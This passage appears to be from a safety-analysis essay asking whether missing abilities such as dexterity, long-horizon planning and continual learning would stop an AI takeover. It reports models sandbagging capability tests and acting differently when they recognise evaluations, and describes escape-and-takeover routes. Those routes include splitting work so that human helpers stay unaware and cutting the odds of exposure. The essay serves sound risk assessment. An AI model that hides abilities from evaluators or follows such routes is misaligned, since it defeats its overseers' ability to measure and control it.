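Greenblatt agreed that his definition was problematic but thought this alternative was worse. He preferred to call an AI takeover-capable once plausible interventions by human institutions, made within a few months, could no longer prevent a takeover. The commenter asked what plausible intervention could permanently stop China if no other country could build powerful AI. Greenblatt replied that delaying a takeover would count as preventing it.

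They did not settle on a definition, but their exchange shows that any fixed list of abilities has a problem, because the defenders may have powerful AI too. A model that could be dangerous with a year's lead over all others could be harmless if the defenders had an equally good one.

### A procedure

These attempts can be combined into a series of steps for testing a claim that AI is safe because it cannot do something.

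1. Fix the outcome. Say whether the concern is takeover, loss of control of one system, or mass deaths, since each has different requirements.
2. Write out the routes to that outcome. Include the resources and access that each needs, and what people would have to do or allow.
3. Remove the ability and see which routes fail. If one survives, the ability is not a blocking gap.
4. For each route that fails, look for a substitute, such as hired people or a software tool.
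5. Ask what level of the ability the route needs, and against which opponents.
6. Ask when AI will reach that level, and whether the route's other requirements will be in place by then.

If the list of routes to takeover is incomplete, we could wrongly conclude that lacking an ability would stop a takeover, because an unlisted route might not need that ability.

### Manual dexterity

Manual dexterity is an easy case. Suppose AI systems cannot control robot hands well enough to solve a Rubik's Cube, replace a computer part or work in a laboratory. TakeOverBench's four scenarios can serve as the routes to takeover.

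None of the four obviously requires an AI system to have dexterous hands of its own. All four require physical work, because computers break down and need repair, but people already do this work for wages. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* similarly points out that an AI system that needed a Rubik's Cube solved could pay or persuade a person to do it.

AI systems that lack dexterity can use human workers instead, but only while people are willing to do the job. If a route involves killing nearly everyone, or if workers refuse to help once they understand who is employing them, the AI systems would need machines that can do the work. Some routes therefore require dexterity, at least in their later stages. Lacking it wouldn't prevent a takeover as long as one workable route leaves willing workers in place.

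The ability is also improving. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) mentions substantial progress on robotics evaluations. That is weak evidence about when robots could maintain a data centre, but anyone relying on this gap should have an estimate of when it might close.

### Long-range planning

Planning over months or years is a much better candidate for a required ability. Bengio and colleagues think loss of control would probably require AI systems to carry out complex plans over long periods, and they judged in February 2026 that systems could not yet do so. Three of TakeOverBench's four scenarios also include long-horizon planning.

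Self-improvement is the only one of the four routes for which the table doesn't list planning as a requirement, and this looks like an omission. Research projects often take weeks or months, so an AI system that does AI research without human direction would probably need to plan over similar periods. Adding that one entry to the table would make planning a requirement of all four routes, so its absence would block them all.

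People could also supply the planning. A company might direct the research itself, with AI systems doing one short task after another. Or governments might, for their own reasons, gradually put AI systems in charge of armed forces and infrastructure, leaving the systems a much shorter plan to carry out. It is uncertain whether these routes could work, but anyone who claims that an inability to plan would stop a takeover needs to rule them out.

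The required level is just as uncertain. TakeOverBench first set its 100% mark for planning at tasks that take a human expert eight hours. A commenter on the launch post objected that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, did not consider eight hours enough for takeover and used 40 hours as a working lower bound. The commenter later called 40 hours only an initial guess at a warning threshold, and pointed out that people can't really start viable companies with plans that take only about a week of work. The site switched to 40 hours before the end of January. The change lowers the score of a model that can handle 16-hour tasks from 200% to 40%.

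METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Because that interval includes 40 hours, the test could not show whether the model's horizon had already passed 40 hours.

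Bengio and colleagues report that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, that trend would reach 40 hours, a working week, after 1.3 doublings, around the end of 2026. It would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, after seven doublings, in the spring of 2030. If a takeover needs week-long plans, short time horizons offer hardly any protection, but if it needs year-long plans, that protection may last several years.

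Both dates could be badly wrong. The trend may speed up or slow down, and succeeding half the time may not be good enough. We can also learn little from the tests about how AI systems handle opponents. An AI system that can finish a week-long software project may do much worse when people are trying to stop it, so a takeover could require more ability than we would infer from the number of hours.

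### The answer depends on the outcome

An AI's inability to do physical work or make long-range plans matters less if the feared outcome is a mass-casualty attack by people using AI. The attackers can do both themselves and may need AI for only one thing, such as specialist knowledge.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* makes this argument about biological weapons. A malicious expert would need only a model with powerful abilities in biology, not a general intelligence. Such a model could help to kill a great many people even if it were very bad at persuasion, unable to copy itself and unaware of being tested, and therefore far from meeting the requirements for takeover.

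The right test for this outcome therefore starts with the attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends specifying who the actor is, what tools they already have, and which bottleneck the model removes or weakens. Testers can then look at changes in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. A model that gives a trained biologist nothing new might make a large difference to a beginner. The reverse is also possible, if using the model's advice well takes expertise that the beginner doesn't have.

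Transformer also asserts that loss of control does rely on artificial general intelligence. It gives no argument for this, and the possibility of self-improvement is a reason to doubt it. A system that was superhuman at AI research and mediocre elsewhere might build a more general system that then took over. General ability could still be necessary for the takeover itself, but people would have had to worry about the narrower system that came first.

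### When a failed test counts as evidence

AI companies already base decisions on abilities their models lack. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. One way to make that case is an inability argument, which, according to *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), is meant to show that a model could not perform a dangerous action even if it were motivated to and nothing else prevented it.

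A direct inability argument relies on testing the dangerous action itself, or something very close to it, while an indirect one relies on testing for a skill that the action supposedly requires. A realistic direct test of manipulation needs human participants. An indirect test might measure situational awareness, strategic planning or theory of mind, on the reasoning that a model without them could not manipulate people.

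Indirect tests are often cheaper and safer, but they can test the wrong ability. Transformer describes the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o as arguably a case of powerful emotional manipulation. If that is right, a model can strongly influence people just by flattering them. A poor score for strategic planning would not have ruled this out. The developer needs evidence both that the tested skill is necessary and that the model lacks it.

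Some arguments confuse unwillingness with inability. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a very strong inability claim, that a system cannot cause serious harm regardless of how anyone modifies or uses it, but the example supports this claim with training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. Such a model may still be able to do what it refuses to do, and someone who removes the training could get it to comply. Anthropic handled this better when it tested Claude Opus 5.5's ability to run covert influence campaigns, because it used a version with reduced safety training.

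Even a test of the right ability is weak evidence if the model scores below what it can do. Testers may give it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. The model may also underperform deliberately. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on ability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use.

Models increasingly recognise tests, which makes it harder to rule out that they are hiding abilities. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the results. The audits show that the model often acts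 on the belief that it is being tested. They don't show that it hid any abilities, because they examined only its conduct.

The system people use may also be more capable than the one testers saw. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reworks Google DeepMind's case that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked either stealth or situational awareness. One unresolved objection is that tools, memory and accumulated context might give a deployed model stealth that the tested model lacked.

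Another objection is that DeepMind tested for both abilities with the same method, so a flaw in it could undermine both findings. According to the paper, there is a strong case for dropping the inability argument and relying on measures that would keep even a capable model under control.

That seems sensible for the strongest models, but inability arguments can still work when a model falls far short. A model that fails every easy version of a task, even with good tools and expert help, probably can't do the hard version. But the best models now pass most of the easy versions. In June 2026 METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, more tests and more information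 from Anthropic to be more confident.

### Company thresholds in practice

Anthropic's biology thresholds show how a company applies this reasoning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of that model, explains two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic considers the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

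Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. Anthropic had found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered "disqualifying" for CB-2, and Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them. Anthropic thinks these weaknesses limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts.

This is an indirect inability argument. It assumes that developing a new weapon requires rare expertise, and concludes that a model with these weaknesses can't supply it. For the third step, the procedure suggests asking whether a route would still work without the model's judgement. Attackers who already had one good expert could rely on that person's judgement and use the model for the rest of the work.

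Anthropic's November tests of Mythos 5.2, whose main results are quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), give some evidence on whether an ability is required. Teams, some of them experts, had 16 hours to produce a report with the model's help. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without it, and in the other 14 of 16 said so. An expert team wrote the highest-rated report. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still made subtle and pervasive errors of judgement, such as overestimating how new an idea was.

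The low feasibility scores suggest that even experts working with the model did not get close to a workable plan in 16 hours. That is reassuring, but less so about a group that had six months.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. He thought such a modest improvement was unlikely to have made the decisive difference. But he wanted to know what higher number would have counted as crossing the threshold, and he was not convinced that this method would catch a sudden jump before it happened. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures.

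There is good reason to share his doubt, because a model that lacks only sound judgement for a given route could take that route as soon as the model, its users or a new tool supplied that judgement. Its other scores might hardly move, so testers who watch for a gradual rise in overall performance could miss the change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, acknowledges something similar in its assessment of misalignment. It lists among its limitations that relevant abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models might be better at acting covertly than the company believes. It would help if companies stated in advance which result would count as crossing a threshold, and tested whether the best workarounds they can find overcome the specific weaknesses they rely on.

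Companies can also measure what a model achieves in ordinary use. For AI research, Anthropic considers whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its own progress, and it found no such doubling for Opus 5.5. It said external testing was consistent with this conclusion, but METR (2026), which tested the model over ten business days, said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. Mowshowitz reports that by November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. The estimate is too close to 2, and too uncertain, to show which of them is right.

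## Accumulating a field's insights over a year

Critics of short AI timelines probably cite continual learning more often than any other missing ability. A person becomes far more useful after a year in a field, while a language model that spends the year answering questions about that field is unchanged unless its developers train it again. This missing ability is a harder test of the critical-path argument than dexterity was.

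### What a researcher gains in a year

After a year in a group that trains small language models, a graduate student might be able to tell from the first hour of a training run that it will fail, though she could not write down how she knows. She would also have a sense of which ideas deserve a week of work, and she and her colleagues would have come up with a few concepts of their own that the next year's projects depend on.

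People call all of this learning, but it covers at least four abilities.

- Remembering means keeping facts and events, such as the fact that the group tried an idea in March and it failed.
- Improving with practice means getting better at a task by doing it, often without being able to say what changed.
- Having a new idea means thinking of something that nobody in the field has thought of. This may take an afternoon.
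- Building a long chain of new ideas means using each one to reach the next. Researchers developed attention, a way for a model to relate distant parts of a text, before they designed the transformer around it, and GPT came later still.

An AI system can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it might have a brilliant idea one day and not remember it the next.

### Why a model with fixed weights struggles

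Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that hold its knowledge and skill, and developers normally leave them fixed after release. Anything new then has to reach the model as text in its context window, which holds the conversation so far and any documents that people or programs add.

Models learn from the text in a session. In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described writing with a model that made bad suggestions for the first four paragraphs. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and told the model how poor its version had been, it began to make good suggestions. When the session ended, the model lost what it had learned about his style.

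A longer context window postpones the loss but requires more computation. In the standard design, a model relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other, so doubling the text quadruples that part of the computation. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks a longer window would not be enough anyway. He is confident that a model given a giant textbook for a wholly unfamiliar science in its window could not understand, criticise and extend the field. He thinks a frozen model can take in information but cannot form the new ways of thinking that a person gets from years of study. He adds that no context window could turn GPT-2 into GPT-5. That is surely true, but GPT-2 was too weak to make much use of any text, so the comparison is weaker evidence about a model that already reasons at expert level.

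Written notes survive the end of a session. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens, keeps half of it free for work, and uses the other half for notes it must always have in view. That half fills in 50 days if the model writes 10,000 tokens of notes a day, or in 500 days if it writes 1,000 and puts everything less urgent in files it can look up. Knowing what to write down is a bigger obstacle to remembering for a year than storage is. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement they had worked hard to find together, because the summary of the earlier session left out the reason for it.

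Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples. It changes the weights, so it can store skills that nobody knows how to put into words. But a day of work provides very few examples, and new training tends to overwrite old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) compared many trained versions of several models and found that versions that learned more new knowledge also lost more of the old, though some gained more than they lost.

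John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now at Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten discussed these trade-offs in September 2026 in Patel's (2026) episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. According to a Chinese report on the discussion, 张雅琦's *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), O'Neill said that when a company updates a model in small steps for a single customer, models trained to copy examples start to lose their general abilities after a few hundred updates. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, changes the weights much less, so it causes less forgetting but also adds little new knowledge.

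Periodic retraining avoids much of this, because developers can mix old and new data and start afresh. Millidge said that companies end up training new base models because any single one eventually stops improving, however long they train it. A new model can absorb lessons from millions of copies of the old one, which no human employee can do, but each copy has to work without those lessons until the new model is ready. The panel expected this wait to shrink from about three months to a week, a day and then an hour, at which point they would consider continual learning solved.

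Notes and long context windows can therefore replace much of the remembering, and fine-tuning and retraining can replace some of the practice. A model can have a single new idea within a session, without any of these. To build a long chain of new ideas, though, it has to use its own earlier concepts as fluently as those it learned in training, and it isn't clear that reading about them in its notes is enough.

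### Patel's case, and how it changed

Patel's 2025 essay made the best-known case that this gap is a major bottleneck. He had spent more than a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and co-write essays. He rated their work 5 out of 10, and it did not improve. He thought human workers are valuable mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements, and less because of raw intelligence.

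He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became.

Patel predicted that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would go away. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor would understand his preferences after six months as well as a human editor would. He expected dramatic effects once AIs could learn on the job like this, because copies in different jobs could pool what they learned. These predictions were about economic value and timelines. He did not claim that AI would be harmless before that point, and he thought it made sense to prepare for misaligned superintelligence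 in 2028.

Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that the saxophone comparison understates what people can do with a model. If the student is a model, the teacher can send in the same student, in the same mental state, as many times as she likes, and the student can use a library of notes and build tools. Mowshowitz was confident that, with enough work, he could write a program that made a robot play the saxophone almost perfectly. He thought that models stuck at the 2025 level without continual learning would still transform the economy, because people would reorganise work around them.

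Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed with much of the essay but put even odds on solving the problem by the end of 2028. He argued that once AI systems program better than people, AI research will speed up so much that an advance that seems due in 2032 will instead arrive within the year. He expected gradual change, with developers fine-tuning models on new work experience weekly at first and later daily. His argument works only if AI systems can speed up research before they have this ability.

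Ryan Greenblatt thought models and people differed in degree. Models were worse at judging whether they had done something well and learned less from each attempt, but both abilities were improving. He also doubted that learning was what held models back in most work, because in 2025 they could not match a person given three hours on a programming task, and people learn little on the job in that time.

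Patel sharpened his objection in *Why I'm moderately bearish in the short term* (December 2025), calling it "super implausible" that an automated researcher could work out the algorithm for AGI without the basic learning abilities of a child. He also noted that AI companies were training models in particular office skills, such as making slides, which they would not need to do if they expected to automate their best researchers soon.

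A year later, he had changed his conclusion. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. When he answered his critics eleven days later, he still held that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. But he now thinks this gap won't block progress, because narrow skill at AI research, where developers can measure results, will produce systems that learn the way people do.

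One person's change of mind isn't strong evidence, and other well-informed people remain unconvinced. When Patel hosted Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in late November, Kokotajlo expected superintelligence in 2027. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

### Whether models can learn from their own conclusions

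Byrnes argues that a model can't keep improving by training on its own conclusions, which would otherwise close the gap quickly. A model could think hard about a question, write up its conclusion, and train on the write-up. He allows that this might work for a while. But some conclusions will be wrong, and training will make the model confident in them. It will then use them to draw further conclusions, more of which will be wrong, and in the long run it will get worse.

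Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. A large sample of its output contains the two answers in that ratio, so training the model on all of it doesn't change how often it gives each answer. To improve, the model needs something that favours the better answer, such as an experiment, a proof checker or a person's judgement.

A commenter replied to Byrnes that people don't accumulate much in one lifetime either. Each generation learns what it can and gives the next a better start, and the commenter argued that models can do the same. A million copies of one model could each gather a week of experience, and a month later the developer could add the results to the training data for the model's successor. Byrnes answered that it makes no real difference whether the model trains itself or its successor, because training passes on the errors along with the insights.

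He is right, but human generations also pass on errors, and science still progresses because people catch many of them. So the dispute depends on how good the checks are. If twenty conclusions each rely on the one before, and each new step has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a check then rejects nine out of ten wrong steps and no correct ones, and the model tries again after each rejection, about 0.5% of the accepted steps are wrong, and the chance that the whole chain is right rises to about 90%.

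Mathematics and much of programming have good ways to check whether an answer is right, but in politics or military strategy there may be no check until it is too late. Byrnes's argument is strongest for the latter fields, where a model would have to rely on its own judgement about what is true. He also points out that people built up mathematics over centuries without proof-checking software, so they must have some way of correcting themselves without it.

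### What the measurements show

Several recent tests measure parts of this ability. The most informative is the benchmark in *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026). It uses ARC puzzles, in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured squares into another. The puzzles need no specialist knowledge, so a model can't do well by recalling facts from its training.

A system works through 200 puzzles that come from 25 rules, and each rule returns eight times with a new grid, often after a long gap. The system can buy worked examples. Each example costs one point, each wrong answer costs one point, and failing a puzzle costs the full budget of 16. Afterwards the researchers freeze the system and give it 100 new puzzles that use the old rules and 100 that use rules it has never met. They compare its average spending, U, with the spending U₀ of an identical system whose memory they wipe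 before every puzzle:

share saved = (U₀ − U) / U₀.

A system that uses 60% of its budget when its memoryless twin uses 80% has saved 0.2/0.8, or 25%.

| Model | What it carries from puzzle to puzzle | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | its own notes, with expert instructions on what to store | 74% | 7% |
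| GLM-5.3 Flash | an automatic library of programs, one for each rule | 81% | 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | an automatic store of past examples | 37% | −1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | an automatic library of programs | 65% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | updated weights | 57% | 29% |

Notes can work very well on familiar rules if someone tells the model what to store. But in the last column, only the 29% is clearly different from zero. Keeping notes made the models better at puzzles they had seen but hardly helped with puzzles in general, while changing the weights helped with both. This fits the view that notes can replace remembering much more easily than practice.

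The 29% came from Qwen learning to imitate the stronger GLM model, which was reading expert instructions that Qwen could not see, and not from Qwen reflecting on its own experience. Lenton and colleagues also tried having Qwen learn from rewards and from its own output, but neither worked. A frontier system has no stronger model to imitate. These results modestly support Byrnes, though Qwen is a small model.

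*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating another small model, Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, and then to answer biology questions, with 500 training examples for each. A method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions raised its finance performance by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. A form of fine-tuning that keeps the model close to its previous version was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

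Another experiment used facts that had changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. The methods that had preserved old skills so well had trouble replacing outdated beliefs. Reinforcement learning was best at updating facts, but it was sensitive to unreliable rewards. On tasks where the model's actions change its environment, both notes and fine-tuning helped at every task length, though success still fell as the tasks grew longer. The best method depends on what is changing, and a researcher faces all of these kinds of change together over a year.

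A system may also remember a fact without being able to use it. *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* introduces ImprintBench, a set of tests built from recent news, changes to software libraries and the histories of individual users. The tests check whether a system replaces an old fact with a new one, combines the new fact with what it already knew, mentions it unprompted when relevant, and admits when it doesn't know something. Systems that look things up and systems that train on new material both failed in systematic ways.

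*ImplicitMemBench* (2026) comes closer to measuring tacit skill. It tests whether models pick up habits from experience, including the habit of avoiding an action that keeps failing. None of the 17 models tested scored above 66% overall. On average, they scored 75% at learning to prefer something but only 17.6% at learning to avoid something. These results date from April 2026, so they are weak evidence about the newest models. The low avoidance score is relevant to takeover because a system that keeps repeating a failed move is easy to catch.

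Nobody has measured how well AI models accumulate insights over a year. The longest of these tests is a sequence of a few hundred puzzles. Most of the detailed results come from small models, and a stronger model might write much better notes. However, Lenton and colleagues also tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, and report that with every model, most of the note-keeping set-ups learned less than a simple store of past examples.

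### What the 2026 proofs show

The mathematics results of 2026 settle one part of the question. Patel recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. In 2025 they reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In autumn 2026 an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. AI systems have produced hundreds of other important results that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had sought for decades.

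AI systems have produced proofs that they could not have looked up, because nobody had written them. This shows that they can produce new ideas, at least in the sense of finding combinations that experts missed. Patel attributes this success to great persistence and a superhuman capacity to connect ideas from neighbouring fields. The argument that AI can't be dangerous because it can only repeat its training data therefore relies on a limitation that AI systems no longer have.

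The philosopher Toby Ord has a better objection. He sees very little evidence so far that AI systems can ask powerful questions or open up profound new fields of mathematics. Patel agrees but draws the opposite conclusion, since the systems solved a Millennium Prize problem "without the ability to ask powerful questions". O'Neill similarly distinguishes research with a clear target from open-ended science. His example is GPT, which began when Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, turned to predicting the next token in large amounts of text while DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games. O'Neill thinks no optimisation would have led there, and nobody knows whether an AI system could make such a jump.

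The proofs don't show whether an AI system can accumulate insights over a year, because they were quick. A long proof requires a chain of new steps, but a system can finish it within one project and keep its intermediate results at hand. People also chose the problems and supplied the concepts used to state them. To show accumulation, a system would have to invent a concept in one project, use it months later to reach a second, and keep building this way without retraining. The improvement from four-digit sums to Navier–Stokes doesn't show this, because it took a series of separately trained models. It is better evidence that successive generations can make up for what one model cannot do.

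The 88 hours also cast doubt on measuring the requirement in years. If a system can do in four days what would take a group of people years, it might need only one long session to build a chain of ideas that would take people a year. A sceptic would do better to specify how many new ideas a takeover needs, each building on the last, than how many months it needs.

### Which routes need this ability

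The four abilities matter to different degrees on different routes. The table gives rough judgements, because nobody has tested any of these routes.

| Route | Remembering | Improving with practice | New ideas | A long chain of new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems that already run important institutions act together | needed | helpful | probably not needed | not needed |
| AI systems escape from a company and seize computer networks | needed | helpful | perhaps, to find unknown security flaws | not needed for the attack itself |
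| AI systems win a long struggle against people who adapt | needed | probably needed | some needed | probably not needed |
| AI systems invent a decisive new technology | needed | needed | needed | probably needed |

Only the last route clearly depends on building up a field's insights. The others mostly require AI systems to apply existing knowledge well. Coup leaders, for example, know which barracks and broadcasting stations matter and whom they can trust, but they do not usually make scientific discoveries first. An AI system would also need to learn such local facts, but it could keep many of them in notes.

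The second route resembles a scenario of Paul Christiano's, which Häggström (2026) summarises in *Timelines are getting crazy short*. A rogue group of AI agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies take over the infrastructure of the internet and then overthrow the US government. None of these steps requires a year of accumulated insight, but the agents are already far better than people by then, because of a burst of automated AI research. If that research needs the missing ability, this route also needs it, at an earlier stage. This automation of AI development is Christiano's main short-term worry in the passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

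It's hard to see why AI systems that already ran the armed forces and the power grid would need to invent anything to take over. Existing knowledge has been enough to seize a country, but no one has ever taken control of all of humanity, so we can't infer that it would be enough to seize the world. Perhaps every route needs some decisive invention, but a sceptic would have to show this.

An inability to improve with practice is more likely to stop a takeover than an inability to accumulate insights. People would respond to an attempted takeover by changing passwords, isolating networks and sharing what they learned about the attackers. A system that couldn't adapt would fall further behind its opponents each week. It could adapt by keeping notes, but in Lenton and colleagues' tests notes helped little with unfamiliar problems. It could also retrain itself, but that takes a lot of computing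 power, which a system hiding on rented servers might not have. A system that controlled an AI company's data centres would have plenty. An inability to improve with practice therefore gives more protection against an escaped system than against one that has taken over its developer, and more in a long struggle than in a short one.

### The claim that this gap need not block danger

People who find AI threatening often assume that it could take over without learning as people do, but few say so outright. The November 2026 interview with Christiano comes close. Patel introduces it by saying Christiano explains why "even a system trained entirely inside a data center" could have abilities that leave people very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. On this view, a system could become dangerous without years of experience in the world.

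That claim is only about where the system gets its training, not about whether a system that learns poorly would be dangerous. Christiano speaks of systems "much better than humans at almost everything", and one part of the interview is titled "Superintelligence will be good at learning from real-world experience". He seems to expect a dangerous system to be able to learn this way by the time it needs to.

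In his 2025 reply to Patel, Greenblatt expected AI systems to fully automate AI research before they matched the best people at learning efficiently on the job. He thought they would make up for slow learning by building practice environments, using enormous amounts of computing power, and teaching a skill once and then copying it to every instance. Patel's position at the end of 2026 is much the same. Both men think this gap in learning won't hold back AI progress because AI research can go ahead without closing it, but that is a separate claim and could be wrong.

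The best objection comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. Anything a system learns in advance is therefore an approximation that it has to keep correcting. If they are right, a system that has only operated in a data centre will misjudge the people and institutions outside it, and will keep misjudging them if it can't learn from its mistakes. Millidge similarly worries that AI could excel on every benchmark and still never cross the gap between simulation and reality.

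This is a serious reason to doubt that training in a data centre would be enough. But human defenders also work from approximations, and an AI system would only have to be less wrong than they are for as long as the contest lasts. That might be possible for a few days, when a system can rely on its context window and its notes, but it looks much harder over a year. Sutton and Javed don't expect this limitation to last. Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable", and the two have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience.

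## How a missing ability can be supplied by other means

An AI system that can't do something itself may still be able to get it done. If it has no hands, it can hire people to do physical work, and if it forgets, it can keep notes. Showing that a missing ability would block a takeover therefore requires ruling out the substitutes too. But each substitute has drawbacks, and a few abilities are hard to replace because a system needs them to use any substitute.

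In *Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an AI agent pays a person to solve a Rubik's Cube. Free software can work out the moves almost instantly, and nearly anyone can turn the faces by following instructions. The agent needs a little money, a way to reach the person, and a way to check the work, which it can do with two photographs taken from opposite corners that together show all six faces. The person also has no reason to wonder what the cube is for. Most jobs in a takeover would be harder to describe and check, and much harder to explain to the person doing them.

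### People who are paid, persuaded or deceived

Besides doing physical work, hired people can open a bank account, sign a lease, talk to a neighbour, or contribute years of expertise. They have to be paid, and they can cause delays, since a person may take a day over an errand that holds up everything else. Hiring works badly when the job is obviously criminal, because the worker may refuse, call the police or blackmail the employer.

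Persuasion can replace money, but it takes more skill. An employer can also hide the purpose of the work by dividing it into harmless-looking pieces. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped enrich uranium, and most of them did not know it was for a bomb. But the project had a government's money and authority, armed guards, and managers who knew the purpose. An AI system would have to do the managing itself or recruit managers who would learn a lot more than the workers.

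Every helper also adds to the risk of exposure. Suppose each has a 2% chance of noticing something and reporting it. With ten helpers, the chance that at least one makes a report is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With fifty, it is about 64%. The real chances would not be independent, because one news story could make all fifty suspicious at once. A careful employer could reduce the risk by making sure that most helpers never learn anything worth reporting.

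### People who share the aim

Some people might knowingly help an AI system take over because they want power themselves. A system that is poor at politics could leave the strategy to a general or a president, who would also bring contacts and the authority to give orders.

In return, the system could help people carry out a coup. Coup plotters usually need many others to obey them, and those others can refuse. The hardliners who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991 failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, censors and clerks, the plotters would need far fewer willing people. They might then succeed in a coup that neither they nor the AI systems could have managed alone. The plotters might already work at an AI company or in a government, where a few people could secretly get AI systems to obey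 them instead of the organisation.

If the plotters stay in charge afterwards, this is a human coup, not an AI takeover. A system that wanted control for itself but had relied on the plotters for strategy could not ask them to plan their own removal. It would have to outmanoeuvre them itself, and they might have kept a way to shut it down. But outmanoeuvring a few people who depend on the system for information and protection may be much easier than defeating a state. The plotters might also hand over decisions one by one because that was easier than governing, in which case the system would need little strategy.

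Human accomplices therefore lower the level of political skill that an AI system needs, but they may not remove the need for it.

### Tools and other AI systems

Software tools are often the best substitute for a narrow skill. A program that solves Rubik's Cubes, for example, is fast, costs almost nothing and won't report the AI using it. Other AI systems can supply broader skills, and in the extreme case a system might build a successor that has the abilities it lacks. But it is difficult for the system to judge whether the resulting work is good.

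*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days in August that the researchers spent studying about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents at work, many of them millions of tokens long. They couldn't read all of this themselves, so they had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. These reading agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One missed a large amount of data when making an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

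The researchers say the investigation would have been completely infeasible without this help. They say they could not rule out that the agents had lied to them. An AI system that handed its work to other AI systems would have the same problem, unless it was much better at checking what it was told.

### Many copies working in parallel

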